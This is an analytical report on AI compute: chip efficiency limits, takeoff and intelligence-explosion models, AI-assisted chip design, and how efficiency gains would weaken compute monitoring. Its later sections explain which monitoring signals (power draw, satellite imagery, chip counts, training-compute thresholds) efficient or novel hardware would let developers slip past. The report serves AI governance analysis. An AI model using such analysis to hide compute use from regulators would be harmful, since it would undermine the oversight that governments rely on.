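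The developer could instead let each AI think for longer. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they ever did in training. The developer could also run each AI faster by using small batches, despite their higher energy use, or use some of the computation for experiments, such as training many small models to compare methods.

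Timing limits all of these uses. Even a chip that existing factories can make takes years to go from a laboratory demonstration to widespread use. In a takeoff lasting a year, only chips already in production would matter.

A gain that came after a software-led rise would take AI to a higher level, but slowly. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, leaving better chips as one of the main ways to make further progress. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, which is close to the 300-fold headroom for ordinary chips. At 40% a year, even the first tenfold gain would take nearly seven years.

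### Compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when the world already has enough chips to run a new kind of AI at large scale as soon as it is developed. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argue in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if hardware is the last thing needed for human-level AI, the first such AI will require one of the largest computers in the world, and the number of copies can grow only as quickly as computation gets cheaper. If the software takes longer, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on it, and once they succeed they can run a huge number of copies at once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a hardware overhang and lists it among the factors that could make takeoff fast.

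By this standard, a large overhang may already exist. Suppose one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain suggests, and chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. Each H100-equivalent could then run one copy, and the Abilene site alone could run about a million. Half of peak is optimistic, and a copy might need far more than 10^15 operations per second. But even if the site could run only 10,000 copies, they would be a very large research staff.

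The same efficiency gain can therefore make takeoff start sooner or make it faster, depending on what developers lack. If more computation is all they need to build human-level AI, they will use the gain at once to train larger models, and takeoff will start sooner. If they are missing an idea, the gain won't bring the start forward much, but it will let them run more copies of the AI on the first day.

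A new chip design adds nothing to the overhang until factories have made the chips and operators have installed them. Software updates take effect much sooner because they run on chips already installed. If an update cut the number of operations each copy needs tenfold, Abilene could go from a million copies to ten million within weeks.

Developers also already use much of their capacity for research, so they can't redirect all of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one company's computation, with 64% going to research that makes AI more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 7% sitting idle. Moving all the company's computation to that research would increase the amount it gets only 1.6-fold.

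### Can software progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

How much an efficiency gain speeds up takeoff depends largely on whether AI research needs more computation as it gets more researchers. If it doesn't, AIs could improve their own software rapidly on existing chips, and efficiency would be a minor factor. If it does, a lack of computation would limit progress even with a very large number of AI researchers.

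Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought think software could well accelerate on its own. Their argument turns on how much harder ideas become to find, which they measure as:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Once AIs do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% from software alone and about 75% if AI also improves chip technology.

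One objection is that recent software progress depended on growing computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements help only in large training runs, with little benefit or even harm in small ones. The transformer, for example, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. If hardware stopped growing, developers would lose the extra benefit that larger runs bring to such improvements, and past estimates of r would be too high.

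Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 times as much computation as in 2025. Its new algorithms look about 3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. The bias is small because a company probably measures its progress every few months, so its training runs don't grow much between measurements. Davidson calls on companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

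Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested directly whether researchers can replace computation. In their model, A is the quality of a company's software, and it improves at a rate proportional to:

A^φ × F(research computation, labour)^λ

The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ captures the loss from working in parallel. The function F combines computation and labour, and its key property is the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computation, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the amount of computation caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

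Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, computation and labour are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1, which makes acceleration on fixed hardware plausible.

A second version gave the opposite answer. It assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of a leading training run, so the input that matters is:

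frontier experiments = research computation ÷ computation in a leading training run

Because training runs grew quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

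The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much computation the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. That assumption is a serious problem for the second version because it effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and similarly concludes that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to leading training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

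Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for its DeepSeek-V3 model took only 2.8 million GPU-hours. This shows that a company can make a strong model with modest hardware. However, the figure excludes earlier experiments, and DeepSeek's researchers could build on ideas that others had tested on larger systems.

### What each view implies for efficiency

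More efficient chips give a company more computation for research and let it do larger training runs. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, if the company increases both tenfold, it can run exactly as many frontier experiments as before, so research doesn't speed up. To run more experiments, it has to keep its leading models smaller than they could be.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a compromise that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

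speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

With the same human staff, ten times the computation makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. If AIs do all the research, ten times the computation can also run ten times as many of them, making progress up to ten times as fast. An efficiency gain would therefore speed up progress more during takeoff than before it.

Before takeoff, the 2.8-fold speed-up would fade as ideas became harder to find. If r is 1, software would end up 2.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Together with the tenfold hardware gain, this would make effective compute 28 times as large.

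At the far end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computation also drives progress in algorithms. In this model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computation. A tenfold efficiency gain would then bring AI progress forward by the time computation takes to grow tenfold, which is 17 to 20 months at the rate OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing.

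| How software progress depends on computation | Eventual value of a 10x gain |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 8–10 months |
| Greenblatt's formula, with r equal to 1 | 12–14 months |
| It grows in step with computation | 17–20 months |

These values apply before AIs take over the research. They also assume that power is the binding limit and that developers can use the whole gain.

More copies may also fail to help if some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let a chip do more AI research from those that let AI do new kinds of tasks. The first kind is like adding more AI researchers. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and no project can be finished without that part, unlimited copies make research at most ten times as fast. Better hardware can help AI take over the remaining tasks only indirectly,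 by allowing developers to train more capable models.

### Anthropic's figures on training

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter replied there that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

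Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because a training run can cost a small fraction of what a company spends on computation. If GB200 chips run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 17 million chip-hours and costs roughly $30 million. You finds that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computation and infrastructure, more than a thousand times as much. Almost all of that money must go to experiments, unreleased models and serving customers.

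So a tenfold efficiency gain would help Anthropic little if it were used only for larger final training runs. It would be far more useful for testing ideas and running AI agents. We also can't infer from Kaplan's statement about algorithms what would have happened on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's spending on computation grew fourfold a year while its researchers found those algorithms.

Some recent progress clearly didn't come from larger initial training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these models to show what reinforcement learning can add. Reinforcement learning also needs computation, since the model has to attempt many tasks, so this is only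 partial evidence that hardware matters less.

A related dispute concerns why Anthropic's research has sped up. The evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to give them more computation too. If Tadepalli is right, computation contributes more to research than METR's breakdown suggests.

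Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to do more of the work of improving algorithms, so progress could keep accelerating even if training runs barely grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A fixed hardware gain would then be worth fewer months of progress, unless the AIs doing the research were short of computation.

### Hardware in formal takeoff models

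In Davidson's model, the supply of computation determines both when developers can train AGI and how many copies they can run afterwards. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests the year when the world can run 10 billion AGIs as one possible end point for takeoff. At one copy per H100-equivalent, the chips in use at the end of 2025 could run about 16 million copies, which is about 600 times fewer. A tenfold efficiency gain would close about a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

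The update that brought the model's date for AGI forward by a decade or more changed hardware, spending and software together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of efficiency.

In GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, the amount of hardware depends on investment. Companies buy chips and fund research on hardware and software, the resulting effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Cheaper computation therefore also makes further investment more attractive. Like Davidson's model, GATE measures hardware by cost, so an efficiency gain that leaves costs almost unchanged has little effect, even if power is scarce.

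The AI Futures Model takes growth in computation as an input and doesn't model chip research. Software progress depends on coding labour, computation for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run). An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so research can speed up for a while without new hardware.

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project estimate that the intelligence explosion would come about a year later if companies limited capabilities research to 15% of their computation from January 2027. For a company that would otherwise have used 64%, that is a 4.3-fold cut. If increases and cuts have symmetrical effects, a tenfold increase in research computation would bring the explosion forward by about 19 months, close to the value when software grows in step with computation. The symmetry is doubtful, because extra computation has diminishing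 returns when good ideas are scarce.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in hardware or human staff. The authors calculate that this would require each one-point rise in capability, measured on an index from Epoch AI, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though this figure has been increasing. The speedup from a one-time hardware gain fades below the 15% threshold but compounds above it, because better AI finds the next improvement sooner.

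## AI that improves its own chips

AI already helps engineers design the chips that run it, and more efficient chips could run more AI chip researchers. This feedback loop could accelerate, because past research on computer hardware has brought large returns. But each new design has to be manufactured before AI can run on it. Even with strong returns and a delay of only one year between a finished design and working chips, a 100-fold efficiency gain would take about ten years.

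### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AIs do all the research on chips and a fixed power supply limits how many of them can run. Chips that are twice as efficient then run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles:

efficiency ∝ (total research)^r

To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one, but twice as many researchers are doing it. So:

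time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

As with software, progress speeds up when r is above 1. Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before if r is 0.7, and 0.71 times as long if r is 2.

The table shows how long the loop would take to reach two possible ceilings. The first is a 100-fold gain (6.6 doublings), which is roughly what ordinary chips have left. The second is a millionfold gain (19.9 doublings), which would bring chips close to the Landauer limit. The first doubling takes two years, matching the recent rate.

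| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 100-fold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 36 years | About 2,150 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 13 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6.1 years | 6.8 years |

If r is 2, a higher ceiling greatly increases the total gain but adds very little time, since the last four orders of magnitude take only eight months. If r is 0.7, the higher ceiling is practically out of reach. Progress is then even slower than the present trend, because the calculation leaves out the growth in budgets and staff that sustains that trend.

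### Forethought's estimates

Forethought calls this the chip technology loop. In its central example, AI takes over all the cognitive research at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (lithography machines). Forethought estimates that each past doubling of hardware research inputs produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. With this ratio, r, equal to 5, the 100-fold gain in the table would take 4.6 years.

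Forethought still gives only about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself. The historical figure covers all research inputs, including equipment, while AI would at first add only cognitive work. Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought thinks r would probably stay above 1 despite both problems. However, its 65% estimate excludes regulation and conflict, so the overall chance is lower.

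Another problem is that Forethought measures the returns to research in FLOP per dollar but its ceiling of about six orders of magnitude in FLOP per joule. This mismatch matters little for past progress, since the two have recently improved at similar rates, but it matters much more for the feedback loop, because doubling a chip's FLOP per joule doesn't always double the number of AIs doing research.

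A second exponent, a, can represent this. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency^a, the ratio between one doubling time and the next becomes 2^(1/r − a), and progress speeds up only if r × a is above 1. With r equal to 5, a has to be above 0.2. The earlier estimates for data centres give these values:

| What limits the number of AI researchers | Extra computation when accelerators become twice as efficient | a |
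|---|---|---|
| Power, and the rest of the site improves equally | 2x | 1 |
| Power, and only the accelerators improve | 1.4x | 0.5 |
| Money, and chips cost the same as before | 1.06–1.15x | 0.1–0.2 |

So a loop that improved only energy efficiency would probably speed up if AIs were short of power, but not if they were short of money. AIs short of money would do better to look for cheaper chips, which is the kind of progress Forethought's historical figure measures.

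The need for physical experiments lowers *a* further, because chip researchers have to make test wafers, measure them and find out whether new materials wear out. If cognitive work and physical testing contribute equally to research, and only the cognitive work grows, *a* is half as large. A site short of power that improved only its accelerators would then have an *a* of 0.25, barely enough for acceleration even if *r* is 5. If cognitive work can't replace physical tests at all, the number of test wafers a factory can process limits how fast research proceeds.

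The value of r is also likely to fall. The energy efficiency of ordinary chips can double only seven or eight more times before it reaches the middle estimate of its ceiling, and industry roadmaps already forecast smaller energy savings from each new manufacturing process. Going further would take nearly reversible circuits or other new hardware, and the history of ordinary chips is weak evidence about the returns to research on such hardware.

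### The time each cycle takes

With r equal to 2 and no delays, the seventh doubling would take three months and the twentieth about a day. No chip factory can work that quickly. Forethought splits the delay for a new chip technology into months to adapt the factories and many more months to print a useful stock of chips.

A full cycle therefore has a minimum length:

cycle time = research + adapting factories + printing and installing chips

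If adapting the factories takes four months, and printing and installing the chips takes eight, a cycle lasts at least a year even if the AIs finish the research in an afternoon. A new chip design can often skip the first step because an existing factory can start printing it straight away. A new ASML machine takes longer because it has to be built and then fitted into customers' production lines. New materials can take longer still.

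The AIs can design the next chip while a factory makes the last one, but they have to use hardware at least a year behind their best design. With this delay and the same starting pace, the r = 2 loop takes about ten years to reach a 100-fold gain, up from six, and about 14 years to reach a millionfold gain, up from seven. These figures are still optimistic because they assume that factories can switch to every improvement immediately and that operators replace all their old chips right away.

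The delays could get shorter. AIs might find faster ways to refit a factory, and in one of Forethought's scenarios a large burst of software progress speeds up refits before the chip loop starts. AI-controlled robots could eventually build the factories too. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that this chip production loop would accelerate by itself. That is higher than its estimate for chip technology, because robots that build more robots can double their own numbers. But the production loop would be the slowest to start, since it depends on advanced robotics and on new factories, which take years to build.

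### Why software would probably move first

Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and use it as training data, but much chipmaking knowledge passes between specialists at companies that don't develop AI. Chip research also involves a wider range of tasks. An AI can test a software change within hours, but it may need a laboratory to find out whether a transistor works.

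Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software would improve faster. If each new model took about three months to train, software research could complete four cycles in the time chip research took to complete one. A developer in a hurry would start by improving models it had already trained. As it ran out of such improvements, it would turn to chip designs that existing factories can make, and later to new manufacturing technology.

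Whether the software loop or the chip loop comes first affects who controls the takeoff. Whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms could run the software loop alone, and Forethought thinks that would most likely be an American company. The chip loop also needs suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. They could slow it down or bargain over it, which would spread power more widely.

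### What AI does in chip design now

To design a chip, engineers decide what its main parts should do, describe the circuits in code, test that code, and turn it into a physical layout. Any one of these steps can take as much labour as a large software project, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designed a simple processor by itself. The paper argues that agents have to cover the whole process, up to the file a factory needs, because any steps left to people would limit the total speed-up, as in Amdahl's law.

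Google has used AI for chip layout the longest. Its AlphaChip system places components on a blank grid one at a time, as if playing a board game, and gets a reward when the finished layout is good (The Stack explains this briefly). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the system practises on parts of older chips and has laid out more of each successive TPU.

Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the published method and found that human experts, a commercial tool and a decades-old search algorithm generally did better. Markov, who wrote the review of computing limits, was also critical. Google replied that Kahng's group had skipped the practice stage and used much less computing power. Google has built TPUs with AlphaChip's layouts, so the layouts are good enough to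 manufacture. To show that they beat the alternatives, someone would have to run all the methods on the same modern chip, but Google keeps its TPU designs secret.

Google's newer AlphaEvolve uses the language model Gemini to propose and test programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that TPU designers now use the system regularly, and that one circuit it proposed went into the next generation of chips. The system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a fast memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google gives no figure for how much energy these changes save across a whole chip.

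Nvidia has used similar methods for years. In 2022 it described PrefixRL, a system that designs arithmetic circuits by trial and error. One of its adders took up a quarter less area than a commercial tool's design at the same speed. A smaller adder usually saves some energy, but adders are only one part of a chip. Nvidia said its Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. It has also trained language models to answer its engineers' questions, write scripts and summarise bug reports.

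General-purpose models can now do much of this work. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested commercial AI agents with tools that translate ordinary program code into circuits. The agents produced better designs when they started from a program and refined the resulting circuit than when they described the circuit directly. One likely reason is that their training data contains far more software than circuit code.

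### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is the clearest example so far of AI helping to improve its own chips. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had taken the chip from design to production in nine months, with help from its own models. That is about half the usual time, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). OpenAI's older models helped engineers design the chip, and OpenAI says its latest models are helping to program it.

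The nine months cover only part of the project. Design work began in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). In June 2026 OpenAI was still testing the chip and planned to use it for customers later that year (Axios, *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, 2026). On that schedule, the project would take about two and a half years from start to first use. If AI had done the nine months' work instantly, the project would still take about 21 months.

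Jalapeño is efficient, but it is not a large advance over Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives a peak of 13.4 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/J. That is about a quarter more than Rubin gets at full power, and roughly what Rubin would get if it kept its full-power speed at 1,800 watts. With 8-bit numbers, Jalapeño performs about a third fewer operations per joule than Rubin.

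OpenAI's stronger claims are about throughput per megawatt and response times, and compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's older Blackwell systems. Specialisation probably explains much of the claimed advantage, since engineers built the chip only to run language models. It isn't designed to train them, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Nobody has published a comparison with the chip the same engineers would have designed without AI.

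OpenAI's work with AMD comes closer to isolating AI's contribution. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% improvement in power, performance and area, a combined measure of a chip's quality. Development that would have taken a year reportedly took less than five months. If the whole 14% went into energy efficiency, it would equal about five months of efficiency progress at the recent rate. In November 2026, OpenAI also described using its models to improve Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits and simple processor cores.

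### New firms and unbuilt chips

Investors are backing companies that want AI to do most of the chip design. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators, was valued at $4 billion after its first large funding round. Its stated aim is "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it", though the product it announces in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* is a language model, a general version of the one behind its design tools. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, AI is cutting the usual 18- to 24-month chip design cycle to less than a year.

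Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claimed in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification that two people wrote. The company says Redwood outperforms Nvidia's small Jetson computer. But Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip, so the two weeks don't include preparing a physical chip layout for manufacturing, making the chip or testing the finished silicon.

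Another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, reportedly delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional in-order core, a simple processor that starts instructions strictly in sequence. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that the lead falls to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. Both figures come from tests before manufacture, and neither applies to AI accelerators.

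| Design | What AI did | Reported result | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's next TPU | Proposed one circuit and helped optimise the design | No figure for the whole chip | Circuit built into the chip |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Helped engineers design the chip | About 1.3x Rubin's 4-bit FLOP/J, 0.6x at 8 bits | Working chips |
| AMD's next flagship GPU | Improved an existing design | 14% on power, performance and area | Not yet released |
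| Redwood | Designed the circuits from a specification | Faster than a Jetson | Reprogrammable chip |
| Frostbite | Designed a new kind of processor | 3.8–4.6x a simple core | Tests before manufacture |

Huxiu considers data the main obstacle for newcomers, because chip companies keep their designs and engineering records private. A start-up that sells its own chips may find this data especially hard to get, since the companies that own it would see the start-up as a competitor. Large chipmakers can train AI on their own records, so they may gain more from the technology than the firms trying to replace them.

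So far, AI has mostly improved circuits and layouts. Better design produced most of Nvidia's past efficiency gains, and it needs no new factories, so it is where AI can improve its own chips fastest. But much less gain from design remains. Most of the remaining potential gains would come from reducing the energy per switch, which depends on new transistors, materials and manufacturing processes.

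AI is beginning to help with chip manufacturing too. Google DeepMind reports that the start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, so the company can model much larger pieces of a chip. Faster simulations can reduce the number of test wafers engineers need, but a factory still has to print and measure the rest.

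## How efficiency gains affect the monitoring of compute

Large-scale computing is easy to monitor partly because it uses a lot of electricity. A 100-fold efficiency gain would cut the power that chips need for a training run of 10^26 operations from about 23 megawatts to 0.23 megawatts, roughly the load of an ordinary building. Records of chip sales would still help with monitoring, but less so if the new chips were also much faster. Better software is a bigger threat to legal thresholds on training compute than more efficient hardware is, because it reduces the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model.

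### What monitoring relies on

Compute monitoring means finding out who has large amounts of AI computing capacity and what they use it for. Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers make the memory and the lithography machines they need. Inspectors can count chips and trace who bought them.

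Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. These need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see, which is how Epoch AI's survey found 99 sites.

Some laws set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls such a threshold the most effective filter available before training, when there is no model to test. Developers count the operations themselves, so a regulator needs evidence such as chip purchases or power use to check their figures.

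### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer spreads 10^26 operations over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The chips have to perform 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, and if training achieves 40% of that, the power needed is:

1.3 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 1.4 × 10^12) = 23 million watts

The table compares this with Rubin and with two imaginary chips that are 100 times as efficient as the H100. The site figures use Epoch AI's estimate of 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs draw:

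| Hardware | Number of chips | Power for the chips | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 33,000 | 23 MW | 56 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,800 | 4.2 MW | 10 MW |
| 100x the efficiency, same speed as the H100 | 33,000 | 0.23 MW | 0.56 MW |
| 100x the efficiency, 100x the speed | 330 | 0.23 MW | 0.56 MW |

Power is already a weak signal of a run this size. The sites in Epoch AI's survey average about 200 megawatts, 20 times what the run would need on Rubin chips. A factor of two in Rubin's advantage comes from using 8-bit numbers, which the laws count the same as 16-bit ones.

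The last two rows assume that servers, networks and cooling improve as much as the accelerators do. If only the accelerators improved, a site with 33,000 of them would still draw about 24 megawatts. At the recent rate of 40% a year, a 100-fold gain would take about 14 years, and a sudden jump is unlikely.

### Which signals would weaken

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's heat output falls by the same factor as its power use. Its cooling equipment and grid connection can shrink too. Barnett suggests using satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records to check sensitive sites without a full inspection. Efficiency gains would make satellite images and power infrastructure less useful for this.

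Monitoring through purchase records depends on the number of chips a developer buys. The developer would still have to buy 33,000 chips if engineers used the efficiency gain to cut each chip's power, but only 330 if they used it to make each chip faster. Nvidia has mostly used its gains for speed, so future training runs of this size will probably need fewer chips as well as less power.

An efficient chip can log its work as easily as an inefficient one, so monitoring based on chips' own records doesn't depend on energy use. Monitors could also still look for the recruitment of researchers. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Recruitment would be a weaker signal if AIs did the research.

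Satellites could still find the largest sites, because developers who are short of power tend to use all the power they have. But a site's power use would reveal little about how many training runs took place there or how large they were. If Oracle's Abilene site kept its present power supply and used chips 100 times as efficient as the H100, it could perform 10^26 operations in about an hour.

Running a finished model is much harder to monitor than training one. Barnett says a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Power use is therefore already a poor way to detect someone running a single copy, and more efficient chips would make it even less reliable. This is one reason Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards.

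### How capabilities spread

Cheaper computation helps both small developers and large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse this with a model that has two steps:

operations = hardware price performance applied to dollars spent

performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to operations

Improving either step lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

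If a dangerous capability appears above a certain level of performance, a developer with a very large budget reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the leading developer has moved on to something more capable. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers, which governments can watch, and then spread to many smaller ones.

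At recent growth rates, with software efficiency improving sixfold a year and each dollar buying 30% more operations each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could reproduce the leader's model after roughly 2.2 years. A one-time tenfold fall in the price of computation would shorten the wait for existing capabilities by about 13 months. It wouldn't shorten the lag for capabilities discovered later, because the leader would reach those sooner too.

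Energy efficiency alone does much less to spread capabilities. If chip prices didn't change, a tenfold efficiency gain would shorten the wait by only two to seven weeks. It would matter more to a developer with plenty of money but little electricity, such as a government with a weak power grid.

The leaders' advantage can be larger or smaller than this model implies. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, which increases their advantage. The advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling or if a leader publishes a model's weights. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large users of computation can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that society should use that time to prepare defences.

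### What happens to a fixed threshold

Better hardware and software both undermine a fixed compute threshold. *Certified Safe* argues that as hardware gets cheaper, more firms can afford to train models above the threshold, so regulators have more models to check. Better software lets developers train dangerous models with fewer operations, and some of these models fall below the threshold.

The first problem is easier to manage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which limits how many firms must meet them. And energy efficiency gains make training only slightly cheaper unless chip prices fall too.

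The second problem has already occurred, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, software improvements alone would reduce it 100-fold in about one to four years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways capability can grow faster than training computation. A model can use more computation when it answers. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's output, or adapt an existing model with typically less than 1% of the computation originally used to train it. More efficient chips make it cheaper to use extra computation for answers at scale, and that computation doesn't count toward a training threshold.

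Barnett's list of ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI includes algorithmic progress and new methods of making chips, but not ordinary improvements in energy efficiency. Leaving them out seems right for thresholds, but it understates how much they reduce the usefulness of satellite and power data for monitoring compute.

### New kinds of hardware

Analog, photonic or neuromorphic chips could come from different factories than today's AI chips. The IBM–Micron prototype, for example, uses an older logic process and stores its weights in flash memory. If chips like this became competitive, controls on the newest lithography machines and on high-bandwidth memory would cover less of the world's AI hardware.

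Export rules would also need revising. The United States rates chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 16,000. Rules adopted in 2023 restrict chips that score 4,800 or more. Lightmatter's photonic processor would score only about 1,050, even if all 16 bits of its number format were counted.

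This score doesn't account for energy use. A chip that ran at a tenth of the speed on a thousandth of the power would score a tenth as much, yet a data centre with a fixed power supply could do 100 times as much computation with such chips if it could get enough of them. To capture this, regulators would have to rate complete systems or add a measure of efficiency. Rules for sales to China also depend on the bandwidth of a chip's DRAM, which is not very informative for a chip that computes inside its own memory.

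Counting operations is even harder. SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", but an analog chip that multiplies by passing a current through a resistor performs neither. If the signal in Microsoft's optical computer passes through its 256 weights 50 times before settling, and each weight counts as a multiplication and an addition, regulators could count 25,600 operations for all the passes or 512 for only the last. For a neuromorphic chip that skips 95% of its work, the total would be 20 times higher if regulators included the skipped operations.

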